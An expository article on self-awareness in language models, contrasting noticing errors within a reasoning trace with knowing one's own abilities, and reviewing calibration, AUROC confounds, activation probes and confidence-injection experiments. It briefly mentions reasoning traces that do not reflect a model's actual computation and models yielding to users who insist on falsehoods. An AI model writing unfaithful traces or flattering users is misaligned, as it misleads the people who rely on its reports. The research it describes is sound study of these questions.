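# Noticing Errors in One's Own Reasoning and Knowing Oneself: Two Kinds of Self-Awareness in Language Models

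## Reasoning in steps, and how self-awareness is measured

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). These programs now solve mathematics problems, write software and carry out long tasks, and they make mistakes in all of these. A model could be aware of its mistakes in two ways. It might notice, while it works, that a line it has just written is wrong. It might also have accurate beliefs about what it is generally good at and how it tends to behave. We need evidence to know whether the two go together in language models, as they more or less do in a competent person.

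Most of the evidence comes from models that reason in writing. A model can answer a hard question straight away, or it can write out intermediate steps first, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. The full series of steps up to the answer is called a trace. The steps affect the answer because the model predicts each token from the text before it, including what it has already written. A number in step 2 is therefore an input to step 3, just like the numbers in the question, and the model can build on a wrong number as readily as on a right one.

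Two kinds of model recur in this research. An instruction-tuned model has learned to predict text from a very large collection of writing and has then been trained to follow requests. A reasoning model has also gone through reinforcement learning on problems: it makes many attempts, and the training strengthens whatever led to a reward, often just for a correct final answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are early examples. *Meta-R1* (2025) reports that such models write "wait" or "alternatively" when they change strategy, which looks a lot like noticing a mistake. However, a reward for the final answer does not directly reward correct steps. In *ProcessBench* (2024), Zheng, Zhang and colleagues had mathematicians check solutions from twelve open models. Among solutions that reached the right answer, 3.5% contained wrong steps on grade-school problems and 51.8% did on the hardest set, which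 was Olympiad level.

A reasoning trace also may not accurately record what the model computes. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) describes a case in which DeepSeek-R1 went through four answer options three times in writing, while a measurement of its internal state pointed to one option with over 90% confidence from the start.

### A trace with one mistake in it

Suppose a model has to multiply 17 by 24 and writes this:

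- Step 1: 17 × 20 = 340
- Step 2: 17 × 4 = 78
- Step 3: 340 + 78 = 418

The product of 17 and 4 is 68, so the answer should be 408. Step 2 is the first error step, meaning the earliest step in a trace that does not follow from the problem and the steps before it.

Step 3 is harder to grade because the addition is correct but one of the numbers in it is wrong. Zheng and colleagues consider the correctness of steps after the first error ambiguous, so models only have to find the first error in their benchmark. By contrast, *Hard2Verify* (2025) counts a step as incorrect if it relies on an earlier error, and *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) gives such a step a separate label, "accumulation error".

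The choice of rule matters a good deal once the model is grading itself. A model that expresses high confidence in step 3 is right about the addition and may be quite wrong about where the trace is heading. "This step is right" and "I am still on track" are different judgements, and Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, has models give a separate percentage for each after every step. The two ratings constrain each other. If $c_i$ is the chance that step $i$ is valid given that all earlier steps are, then the chance $g_k$ that everything up to step $k$ is valid is the product

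$$g_k = c_1 \times c_2 \times \dots \times c_k.$$

If three steps are each rated 95%, the on-track rating after the third is about 86%. A model that had noticed the slip in the example would rate step 2 low and step 3 high, but give both steps a low on-track rating.

The same three lines raise both questions about self-awareness. One is whether the model noticed the error in step 2, and the other is whether it knows that it tends to make mistakes in multiplication. A model that knew about this tendency could warn a user before it started that it might get 17 × 24 wrong, and still not know afterward which line was wrong.

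### Ways of asking a model

The easiest method is to read a model's reasoning trace without asking the model anything. *AbductionBench* (2026) includes a prompt that has a language model count two kinds of event in a numbered trace: claims that later steps contradict without acknowledgement, and places where the writer of the trace explicitly recognises an earlier error and changes direction. A model could detect a problem without writing about it, so researchers also use more direct methods.

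One way to measure self-awareness is to ask the model to state its confidence in its own work, as a number or a phrase, before, during or after the task. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) gives a model its own unfinished chain of thought and asks for the probability that the path ends in a correct answer, with 0% reserved for reasoning that contains a fatal flaw. Stated confidence differs from the probability that the model assigns to its tokens as it writes them. *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution* (2026) points out that token probability can be high for a logically flawed step, and low for a correct step because the step is novel.

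Stating a confidence number has no consequences for the model, so some researchers prefer to ask it for a decision. In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, Cacioli (2026) tested 20 models on 524 items. On most items, the model answered and then chose whether to keep or withdraw its answer. His main measure is the withdrawal rate on wrong answers minus the withdrawal rate on right ones. A model that withdraws 6 of 10 wrong answers and 1 of 10 right answers scores 60 − 10 = 50 percentage points. He subtracts the second rate because a high withdrawal rate alone can simply reflect caution. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 91% to 99% of its answers on the five tasks of this form, and on four of those tasks every answer it gave was correct.

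Both of these methods depend on what the model is willing or able to report. A probe does not. As a model processes text, each layer of its network computes a long list of numbers, its activations, and a probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property from them. The recipe that Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) give in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* is typical. They have a model solve 100 mathematics problems, record its activations $\mathbf{h}$ at the last token of each trace, and label each trace by whether its final answer is wrong. Then they fit a set of weights $\mathbf{w}$ and a constant $b$ so that

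$$p(\text{error}) = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b)$$

comes out high for the wrong traces and low for the right ones. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The final test is on problems that played no part in the fitting.

A successful probe shows that the activations carry information about error, but not that the model uses that information, because researchers supplied the labels and found the probe's weights. A probe trained only on final answers might also mark the whole 418 trace as a likely failure without picking out step 2.

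The last method is to write text into the model's turn. A chat model receives a conversation as one long text, with markers that separate the user's words from its own, and continues from the end of that text. An experimenter can therefore insert words that are marked as the model's own. Theron cuts a trace off just after the first error step, fills in both confidence ratings at either 10% or 95%, and lets the model continue. If the model reaches the right answer more often with the 10% ratings, then written doubt changes what it does next, whether or not it would have expressed that doubt unprompted.

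Experimenters can also plant mistakes, by taking a trace in which the model correctly wrote 68 and changing the 68 to 78. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) tests models on context into which experimenters inserted errors without telling the models. The location of a planted error is certain, whereas a judge has to find the errors a model makes itself, and can miss them. The judge Theron used, Claude Opus 5.5, located the exact first error in 85 of 100 faulty traces from an existing benchmark. But planted errors may be a poor substitute for the model's own. A model's own error was likely enough under the model for it to write, whereas it might almost never have produced a planted 78, which would make the planted error much easier to spot.

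### Calibration and discrimination

Once a model has given its confidence in many answers, there are two things to check. Psychologists have long distinguished them, but Fleming and Lau (2014) warn in *How to measure metacognition* that people often conflate them when interpreting data.

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate. If a model's stated confidence is 80% on each of ten problems and it solves eight, it is perfectly calibrated on those ten. If it solves five, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points.

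Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC ("area under the receiver operating characteristic curve"), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Suppose a model gives 90% and 70% confidence to two right answers, and 80% and 60% to two wrong ones. The right answer has higher confidence in three of the four possible pairs, all except 70% against 80%, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0.

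A model can do perfectly on calibration or discrimination and badly on the other. A model that reports 80% confidence in every answer and solves eight problems in ten is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. A model that assigns 99% to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one has an AUROC of 1.0, but its calibration is terrible if it is right only half the time. Discrimination is the more informative measure of whether a model notices its mistakes.

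Even so, a model can get a good AUROC without noticing any of its errors. For example, a model might assign 90% confidence to each of ten additions and get nine right, then assign 50% to each of ten multiplications and get five right. Overall, its calibration is perfect and its AUROC is about 0.74. Yet within each type of problem, its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. Its confidence reflects only a correct general belief that it is worse at multiplication. When a test mixes easy and hard problems, a good AUROC can therefore come from general self-knowledge rather than awareness of particular errors.

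The remedy is a within-problem comparison, in which the model attempts the same problem several times and researchers compare its right attempts with its wrong ones. Yuan and colleagues do this with five traces for each of 50 problems. Researchers also need to account for a step's position in the trace. If every step from the first error onwards counts as off track, late steps are off track more often than early ones. Theron found that predicting whether a step was off track from its number alone, without any confidence rating, gave AUROCs between 0.69 and 0.74.

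### Monitoring and control

Even if the model in the example registered that 78 was wrong, it might still carry on to 418. Researchers describe that possibility using a distinction from the psychology of memory. *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) splits thinking into an object-level, which does the task, and a meta-level, which represents how the task is going. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object-level up to the meta-level. Control is the flow down, by which the meta-level starts, continues or stops what the object-level is doing. In the multiplication trace, registering that step 2 is wrong would be monitoring, and going back to replace 78 with 68 would be control.

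In people, monitoring and control can fail separately, and it is often hard to tell which has failed. Nelson and Narens describe an experiment in which students studied each item until they were sure they would recall it, but later recalled only 49% of the items. The students may have misjudged what they had learned (a failure of monitoring), or judged it well enough and stopped studying anyway (a failure of control).

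Behavioural tests of language models have the same difficulty. Five of the models in Cacioli's study kept nearly all their answers, right or wrong, which he describes as consistent with monitoring without control. The pattern is just as consistent with no monitoring. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers need evidence of monitoring other than the decision to keep an answer, such as a probe or a confidence rating that separates wrong answers from right ones.

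Sometimes a model monitors its own reasoning but a separate program controls what it does next. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) describes a program that prompts a model to assess itself before it starts and again after each attempt. A separately learned rule then determines whether to stop, retry or combine several attempts. An improvement in the final answers would therefore be evidence that the self-assessments are informative, but not that the model would act on them by itself.

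Psychologists call this kind of self-awareness metacognition, but researchers who study language models use the term fairly loosely. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), finds no agreed definition and notes that many papers apply the term to any model that reflects on its output and revises it. A model may do this without monitoring its own thinking. For example, a model that rereads "17 × 4 = 78" and corrects it could have corrected the same error in someone else's work.

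## Noticing a mistake and knowing oneself: the two notions defined

Noticing the error in step 2 of the 418 trace is a judgement about one line, whereas a model's knowledge that it is unreliable at multiplication is a judgement about its general ability. Psychologists make a similar distinction. Liu and colleagues separate metacognitive knowledge, which is what people know about their own thinking and capabilities, from metacognitive experience, which includes states that arise during a task, such as a feeling of confidence. Nobody can check a language model's feelings directly, so the definitions below are based on what a judgement is about and how an experimenter would test it.

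### What each judgement estimates

Suppose a model works on a problem $x$ and writes the steps $s_1, s_2, \dots, s_K$. Let $w_k$ be 1 if step $k$ does not follow from the problem and the steps before it, and 0 if it does. The model's estimate of $w_k$ is

$$\hat{w}_k = \text{the model's probability that } w_k = 1, \text{ given } x, s_1, \dots, s_k.$$

Step-level error awareness is a model's ability to make this estimate accurately for its own traces, giving a high $\hat{w}_k$ to wrong steps and a low one to correct steps. In the 418 trace, $w_2 = 1$ while $w_1$ and $w_3$ are 0. The model can express the estimate in words instead of a number, as when it writes "wait, that should be 68" to indicate a high $\hat{w}_2$.

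Self-knowledge concerns quantities that no single trace contains. For an ability, the quantity is a success rate,

$$\theta(x) = \Pr(\text{the model solves } x),$$

which is the fraction of attempts that would succeed if the model tried $x$ a very large number of times. Averaging over many problems gives a success rate for a type of problem, such as two-digit multiplication. For a behavioural tendency, the quantity is

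$$\pi(b \mid s) = \Pr(\text{the model does } b \text{ in situation } s).$$

A model has self-knowledge to the extent that its beliefs about $\theta$ and $\pi$ are close to the true values. Both $\theta$ and $\pi$ are standing properties because they hold across attempts, but they are specific to one version of a model under one set of conditions. Further training, or even a different prompt, can change them.

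| | Step-level error awareness | Self-knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Object | One step of one trace | A success rate or a way of behaving |
| Time | Concerns a line the model has already written | Holds before, during and after an attempt |
| Evidence | The problem and the text so far | Training, past attempts, or a guess from the kind of problem |
| Test of accuracy | Check that step | Count outcomes over many attempts or situations |

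To judge step 2, a model needs some arithmetic and the text in front of it. That text doesn't show how often the model gets such products wrong, so a belief about its success rate must rest on other evidence.

The two abilities are also tested differently. Checking step 2 once shows whether the model judged it correctly. A single failed attempt cannot show that a 90% forecast was wrong, because a model with a 90% success rate still fails one time in ten, so researchers have to have the model attempt the problem many times. Even after thirty attempts at a problem that the model solves half the time, the measured success rate has a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

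Partway through a trace, a model can also estimate the chance that this particular attempt will succeed, which doesn't fit neatly under either definition. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trains models to state this chance after every move in text-based games and a simulated web shop. The target is $P(Y = 1 \mid h_t)$, where $Y$ is 1 if the attempt succeeds and $h_t$ is everything that has happened up to move $t$. Before the first move, this equals $\theta(x)$. Later it also depends on how the attempt is going. Hathidara deliberately avoids grading individual moves because many different moves can lead to success in such tasks.

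### Abilities, tendencies and self-models

A model's belief about an ability, such as that it solves 60% of a certain kind of problem, can be checked by comparing its answers with the correct ones. A model can also have beliefs about its tendencies, which may not involve a right answer. For example, it might usually take the safer of two bets, or give way when a user insists on something false. It can predict this behaviour correctly or incorrectly whether or not the behaviour is good.

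A model can also use different shortcuts to form the two kinds of belief. It can predict its own success fairly well just by knowing which problems are hard for most solvers. Knowing difficulty doesn't help it predict which of two equally easy options it will choose, but it could still guess from how language models usually behave. It can use either shortcut to predict a tendency to make a certain mistake, such as dropping minus signs.

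Self-knowledge also differs from a self-model, which is whatever in the system produces its beliefs about itself. Self-knowledge is a matter of how accurate those beliefs are. Suppose a developer correctly writes in a model's instructions that it often gets long multiplication wrong, and the model repeats this to users. The model has an accurate belief about itself, but it got the belief from the developer and may be unable to predict how well it does long division. A self-model would produce predictions for situations that nobody had described to it, though those predictions could be bad. A model that consistently overrates itself across hundreds of new tasks may well have a self-model, but it has poor self-knowledge.

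Evidence for a self-model therefore has to come from new situations. It also has to rule out that the language model is predicting how solvers in general would do.

### P(True) and P(IK)

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), at the AI company Anthropic, drew an early version of this contrast in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They measured two probabilities. P(True) is the probability that a specific answer is correct. P(IK), short for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, without reference to any particular answer.

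To measure P(True), they had a model answer a question, then showed it the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "true". To measure P(IK), they collected 30 answers to each question and counted how many were right. They then gave the model an extra numerical output and trained it to predict the success rate from the question alone. If 20 of the 30 answers were right, the training pushed the output towards two thirds.

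Kadavath and colleagues call the first a question about the world and the second a question about the model. Whether Thomas Jefferson was the third president of the United States does not depend on who gave that answer. Whether a reasoning step is correct does not depend on who wrote it either, so judging a step counts as self-awareness here only because the step is the model's own.

If both probabilities are well calibrated, P(IK) should equal the average of P(True) over the answers that the model would give:

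$$P(\text{IK} \mid q) = \sum_a \Pr(\text{the model answers } a \mid q) \times P(\text{True} \mid q, a).$$

For example, suppose a model answers "Jefferson" 60% of the time with a P(True) of 0.9, and "Monroe" 40% of the time with a P(True) of 0.05. Its P(IK) should be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.56. If it gave both answers a P(True) of 0.56 instead, its P(IK) should still be 0.56, so a model can have an accurate P(IK) even when its P(True) doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

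P(True) is closer to error awareness because it can differ between two answers to the same question, but it isn't an assessment of individual steps. The answer "Jefferson" has no steps, and when Kadavath and colleagues applied P(True) to grade-school mathematics, where the model wrote out its reasoning, the model judged each solution only as a whole. A low P(True) for the 418 solution would be correct without identifying step 2, as would the output of a probe trained only on final answers. A high P(True) can be correct even when a step is wrong, because some traces with wrong steps reach the right answer. A model that gave a low P(True) to every answer to a hard question would also do well on a mixed set of questions without assessing any answer.

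Kadavath and colleagues point out that a model trained to predict P(IK) could be learning how hard a question is in general rather than whether it knows the answer. To separate these possibilities, they trained P(IK) in two models, A and B, which had the same size and design but had learned from different text. They then compared each model's average P(IK) on trivia questions that only one of the two got right. Model A averaged 46.3% on the questions that only A got right and 40.8% on those that only B got right. Model B averaged 47.7% on the questions that only B got right and 40.9% on the others. Both gaps suggest self-knowledge, but they are small, at 5.5 and 6.8 percentage points.

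A second comparison gave a mixed result. When the researchers trained a predictor of B's successes, starting from B gave an AUROC of 0.872 and starting from A gave 0.846. For A's successes, both starting points gave 0.863. If each model had a rich self-model, it should have been the better starting point for predicting its own successes in both cases. P(IK) seems to have mostly captured difficulty that the two models shared.

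P(IK) carried over to new situations, as a self-model should. When the largest model was trained only on trivia questions, its P(IK) separated arithmetic questions it could answer from those it couldn't with an AUROC of 0.928, but its AUROC was only 0.624 on grade-school word problems. P(IK) for an obscure question about a state's rodeo hall of fame rose from 18% to 78% when the researchers added an encyclopedia article containing the answer. But a score based only on difficulty would also rise when tasks or questions became easier.

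Hints had a similar effect. P(IK) on a word problem generally rose as the researchers showed the model more of a correct solution. Bad hints, taken from the model's own reasoning toward a wrong answer, produced a lower P(IK) than good hints but still partly fooled the model. A model that estimates P(IK) from a partial solution is doing much the same as Hathidara's models do in the middle of a game. Its estimate responds to errors in the text but doesn't locate them.

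Because the researchers supplied the labels and retrained the whole model, P(IK) shows what a model can learn about its success rate, not what it believed beforehand. A success rate is also not quite the same as knowledge. A model asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 would be right about 75% of the time if it picked whole numbers at random, an example Kadavath and colleagues credit to Owain Evans.

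### How one score can mix the two notions

Confidence that depended only on the type of problem had an AUROC of 0.74 in the example of additions and multiplications, but such confidence can score much higher. Suppose a model attempts 200 problems ten times each. It solves each of 100 easy problems in nine of its ten attempts, and each of 100 hard problems in one. Its confidence is 90% on every attempt at an easy problem and 10% on every attempt at a hard one.

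There are 1,000 right attempts and 1,000 wrong ones, which makes a million pairs of one right and one wrong attempt:

- In 810,000 pairs, the right attempt is at an easy problem and the wrong one is at a hard problem, so the right attempt has higher confidence.
- In 180,000 pairs, both problems are easy or both are hard, so the confidence is tied and each pair counts as half.
- In 10,000 pairs, the right attempt is at a hard problem and the wrong one is at an easy problem, so the right attempt has lower confidence.

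The AUROC is (810,000 + 90,000) / 1,000,000 = 0.90, which most researchers would consider strong. But the model has the same confidence on every attempt at a given problem, so the AUROC within each problem is 0.5, and the model has detected none of its 1,000 failures.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives a formula for the mixture:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda \times \text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1 - \lambda) \times \text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}.$$

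Here $\lambda$ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both attempts are at the same problem. In the example, each problem has nine such pairs, so there are 1,800 in total and $\lambda$ is 0.18%. The score of 0.5 on those pairs therefore has almost no effect on the pooled score. If a study uses only one attempt per problem, $\lambda$ is zero and the pooled score includes no within-problem comparisons.

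Real data look a lot like the example. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, tested five reasoning models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. They measured token certainty instead of asking the models for their confidence. One such measure was how far the model's top choice for the next token was ahead of its twentieth. The AUROC for token certainty was 0.799 for all pairs, 0.801 for pairs from different questions and only 0.583 for pairs from the same question. On average, about 99% of the pairs came from different questions.

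A predictor can even score well without reading the traces. Bulut used the outcomes of the other attempts at the same problem to predict whether each of 192,315 DeepSeek-R1 solutions was correct. Most problems had only one other attempt. The AUROC was 0.873, well within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 reported for published probes.

Bulut also rebuilt one of those probes, which reads a model's activations four tokens into its trace. Its AUROC was 0.849 when pooled across problems but 0.496 within problems, which is indistinguishable from guessing. Four tokens is too early for the model to have finished a step or made a mistake in one, so the probe was presumably detecting something about the problem.

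Confidence can still differ between right and wrong attempts at the same question. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports two pooled results, each over about 1,000 questions on which a model gave both right and wrong answers. A probe reached within-question AUROCs of 0.650 and 0.637, and stated confidence reached 0.596 and 0.544. All four are above chance, but not by much. Zhou and colleagues found that the within-question signal in token certainty is close to chance early in a response and stronger near the end. This makes sense because attempts at the same question start to differ in quality only as the model writes them.

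A within-problem comparison removes the effect of difficulty, but it still compares whole attempts. If a model tends to write longer traces when it fails, a score based only on length could separate right attempts from wrong ones. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) controls for this by fitting the relationship between length and confidence within problems, subtracting it, and calculating the AUROC from what remains. To study individual steps, researchers also need to compare wrong steps with correct steps at the same position.

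AUROC also depends on how good a model is at the task itself, which complicates comparisons between models. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, recommend a correction from psychology for tasks with two possible answers. They first measure how well a model tells the two cases apart, written as $d'$. They then calculate the $d'$ an ideal judge would need to produce the model's confidence ratings and divide it by the model's actual $d'$. A ratio of 1 means that the ratings reflect all the information the model had when it answered. When the task was to decide whether someone had deleted a "the" from a sentence, GPT-5's $d'$ was more than double that of the other two models. Its ratio was also higher, but not by enough for the researchers to consider the difference meaningful in practice.

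### The reverse case: a checker with no forecast

A model with the opposite profile would forecast a 50% chance of success before attempting each of the same 200 problems. After writing a trace, it would mark every wrong step and no correct ones.

This model has perfect step-level error awareness, but its forecasts are all the same, so their AUROC is 0.5. They are 40 percentage points too low for the easy problems and 40 points too high for the hard ones. The forecasts would be of little use in deciding which problems to give the model, though its error awareness would be very useful to someone reading its solutions.

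But half of its 2,000 attempts succeed, so its forecasts are perfectly calibrated overall. Researchers who measured only calibration would conclude that this model knows its own abilities very well. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) does not highlight the best calibration scores in its comparison of methods, because methods that flatten confidence towards a single value can reach a calibration error near zero.

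In the main experiment, Hathidara trained a model on household tasks in a text-based game and rewarded it for confidence that matched the outcome. Calibration error fell from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115, depending on the version of the reward. But average confidence also fell, from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%, and only 5.7% of all moves belonged to successful attempts. Hathidara therefore attributes much of the improvement to the model learning that it usually fails.

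Discrimination also improved, with the pooled AUROC over the first three moves rising from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790. But Hathidara found no reliable gain when comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task. The model had become better at recognising which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts at a given task. In a second game, discrimination within tasks improved during the first few moves, but the improvement disappeared over the full attempt.

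### Hard cases

A remark such as "I feel off track", which names no step, is difficult to classify. It is a judgement about the current trace, so it is not simply self-knowledge, but it isn't yet a judgement about a step. A series of such judgements can point to a particular step. If a model's on-track rating is 95% after step 1 and 20% after step 2, the product rule implies that it gives step 2 only about a 21% chance of being valid. The drop could have another cause, such as the model reaching a part of the problem that it always finds hard. Theron therefore compares the drop at a first error with the change at the same step number in correct attempts at the same problem. An off-track feeling should count as step-level awareness only if it passes a comparison of this kind.

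"I often drop a minus sign" is a claim about a tendency, even if the model writes it in the middle of a trace. It can be true when every sign in the trace is correct, but the model might also have written it because it had just dropped one. An experimenter could test this by comparing how often the remark appears after a dropped sign and after a correct one. If the rates are the same, the remark expresses at most self-knowledge. If it appears mainly after dropped signs, something in the model is also responding to the error. The remark would not count as a self-correction in either case under the prompt used in *AbductionBench*, which requires the model to recognise an error and change direction. This rule also excludes errors that the model recognises but leaves in place, so it measures monitoring and control together.

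A model can make errors that cancel out. For example, it might write 17 × 4 = 78 and then 340 + 78 = 408, where both steps are wrong but the answer is right. Under the definition above, a model that marks step 2 as wrong is correct, even though its attempt succeeds. Of the 2,017 traces in which Theron's judge found a wrong step, 231 (about 11%) still reached the right answer. In these traces, the errors may have cancelled, the wrong step may not have mattered, or the model may have repaired it later. If researchers label steps by the final answer, they will count a correct warning in such a trace as a false alarm.

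The opposite problem is a model doubting a correct step. One instance is little evidence that the model lacks error awareness. If a model is well calibrated, seven in ten of the steps it rates at 70% will be correct, so it should have some doubt about many correct steps. Doubting correct and wrong steps equally is stronger evidence against error awareness. Unfounded doubt can also hurt performance. When Theron inserted low confidence ratings after correct steps, solve rates fell by up to 22.8 percentage points.

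A model can also break an instruction without writing anything false. If a user asks for the working in French and the model writes it in English, "17 times 4 is 68" is still a valid step. Noticing the slip would still be awareness of an event in the trace, and knowing that one often ignores such requests would still be self-knowledge about a tendency. But such a slip is not an error in the sense of $w_k$ unless the instruction changes the right answer, as a request to work in base 8 does, and a model that is good at catching false steps may not be good at catching slips of this kind. Theron's procedure separates the two kinds of failure. Of 15,200 traces, 1,881 broke the required format, for example by leaving out a confidence rating, and Theron removed these before the judge looked for wrong steps.

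## Do models notice their mistakes while they reason?

In 2023 the evidence suggested that models did not notice their mistakes while they reasoned. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer a question, review the answer for problems, and answer again, without telling them whether they had been right. On grade-school word problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. Accuracy for Meta's open model Llama 2 fell from 62.0% to 36.5%.

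Earlier studies had found improvements because the researchers used the correct answers to decide when to stop reviewing, so a model never reviewed an answer that was already correct. With the same stopping rule, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5%. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge their own reasoning. However, asking a model to look for problems also encourages it to find some. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice commonsense questions dropped from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review, and Huang and colleagues suspect that the request itself pushed it towards other options.

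Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding a mistake separately from fixing it. They collected 2,186 reasoning traces that Google's PaLM 2 had written on tasks such as sorting words alphabetically, and labelled the first mistake, if any, in each. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, gave the exact location of the mistake or correctly reported that there was none in 52.9% of traces. PaLM 2 did so in at most 24.7%, even though it had written the traces itself.

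They then used the true locations of the mistakes. A program cut each trace just before the mistake, had PaLM 2 rewrite that step until it differed from the original, and let it finish the trace. Depending on the task, this corrected 18% to 44% of the wrong answers. Cutting at a random step corrected only 5% to 22%, so using the true location helped considerably. But PaLM 2 never had to work out what was wrong, because the program removed the mistaken step and tried to keep the model from repeating it.

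Reasoning models now reconsider their work without being prompted again, so researchers can look for signs that a model noticed a mistake in the same trace, immediately after the mistake.

### Confidence at the first wrong step

Theron tested four open instruction-tuned models: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Phi-4. The first three have 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and Phi-4 has 14.7 billion. The models made 15,200 attempts at grade-school and moderately hard competition mathematics, eight per problem. After every step, the model rated that step and then all its reasoning so far.

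Theron kept only the problems that a model solved in 15% to 85% of its correctly formatted attempts. The model sometimes solves these problems, so its failures are not simply due to the problems being too hard for it. This left 3,873 traces, and the judge, Claude Opus 5.5, found a wrong step in 2,017 of them.

The judge received a reference solution and the trace with all the ratings removed, so the model's confidence could not influence its verdicts. It was told not to count a step as an error if the step reasoned correctly from an earlier wrong result. In the validation on existing benchmark traces, it located the first error to within one step in 94 of 100 faulty traces and found no errors in 97 of 100 correct ones. Theron also checked 30 of the experiment's own traces by hand, without seeing the judge's verdicts, and agreed with it exactly on 28.

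The models' ratings barely responded to their mistakes:

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average on-track rating at the first error | 95.1% | 97.2% | 99.2% | 99.9% |
| Average on-track rating in correct traces | 95.5% | 99.3% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Errors at which the rating fell by 10 points or more | 1.6% | 8.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Matching correct steps with such a fall | 1.4% | 4.1% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
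| AUROC of the on-track rating, among steps with the same number | 0.537 | 0.561 | 0.525 | 0.500 |

Llama shows the clearest sign of noticing its mistakes. Its on-track rating fell by 1.23 points more at an error than at the same step number in correct attempts at the same problem (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 1.94). The effect is probably real, but it would be of little use for catching errors, because over 91% of Llama's errors came with no visible drop in the rating.

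The AUROC stayed close to 0.5 even though it counts every step from the first error onwards as off track, so noticing an error a step or two late would still have raised it. It also compares steps across different problems, so a general sense of which problems are hard could have raised it too. The lowest on-track rating in a trace was also a poor guide to whether the trace contained an error, with AUROCs of 0.508 to 0.550.

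The percentages may also not reflect any assessment at all. If a model writes 100% after nearly every step, its ratings can't reveal doubt, whatever its internal state. The two ratings are also inconsistent with each other. By the product rule, doubts about individual steps should accumulate in the on-track rating, but Qwen's on-track rating at the first error was 9.2 points higher than the product of its step ratings. The models seem mostly to reuse one rating as the other.

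Theron considers three explanations. A model may be inclined to keep affirming a step it has just written. It may be unable to evaluate such steps at all. Or it may register the error internally without the percentage reflecting it. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. Activation probes can provide evidence about the last one, and having a model check the same steps in a fresh prompt would provide evidence about the first.

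Theron also tested whether a model that expresses doubt after an error quickly regains confidence. Across 117 confidence drops of at least 10 points, ratings recovered no faster after errors than in correct traces. Llama accounted for 88 of those drops, so this result provides very little evidence about the other three models.

### Planting the doubt

A model that writes 17 × 4 = 78 and carries on to 418 may have failed to notice the error, or it may have noticed and been unable to fix it. To distinguish between these explanations, Theron wrote a low rating in the model's name, as if it had expressed doubt. The rating should help if the model could fix its errors but had not noticed them, and should make no difference if it could not fix them at all.

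For each model except Phi-4, Theron took 80 traces with an error, cut each just after the wrong step, and had the model continue eight times under each condition. For Phi-4, only 25 problems fell within the 15% to 85% range, so Theron used 25 traces. Because the 10% and 95% ratings have the same format, a difference in results should come from the number, not the interruption.

| Share of continuations reaching the right answer | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Phi-4 |
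|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own ratings left in place | 21.4% | 13.4% | 6.6% | 3.0% |
| Both ratings set to 95% | 21.2% | 10.6% | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| Both ratings set to 10% | 27.5% | 20.8% | 8.4% | 24.5% |
| A sentence saying that the step contains an error | 37.0% | 35.2% | 13.3% | 43.0% |

The 10% rating raised the success rate by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points compared with the 95% rating. Phi-4's own on-track rating never fell by 10 points at an error, yet it found the right answer in almost a quarter of continuations when the text expressed doubt. So at least some of its failures were not due to an inability to correct mistakes.

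Theron concludes that detection is the main bottleneck, but the last row of the table suggests that repair is a serious limit too. Even when a sentence pointed to the wrong step, the models failed in 57% to 87% of continuations. They had solved these problems in roughly 42% to 61% of their ordinary attempts, so they might have done better by starting again. The comparison is rough, though, because the two sets of attempts weight the problems differently.

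Low on-track ratings also led to more errors when the step was correct. With Llama, the share of continuations that stayed correct fell from 81.8% under the 95% rating to 68.8% under the 10% rating. When the instructions also said to re-examine earlier steps if the rating was below 50%, the share fell from 76.2% to 53.4%, the largest drop in the study.

Under that instruction and a 10% rating, Llama wrote words such as "wait" or "recalculate" in 92.3% of continuations from a wrong step and 91.7% of continuations from a correct one. It was responding to the rating, almost regardless of whether the step was wrong. This is control without monitoring, meaning that the model responds to a signal of doubt without checking whether the doubt is justified.

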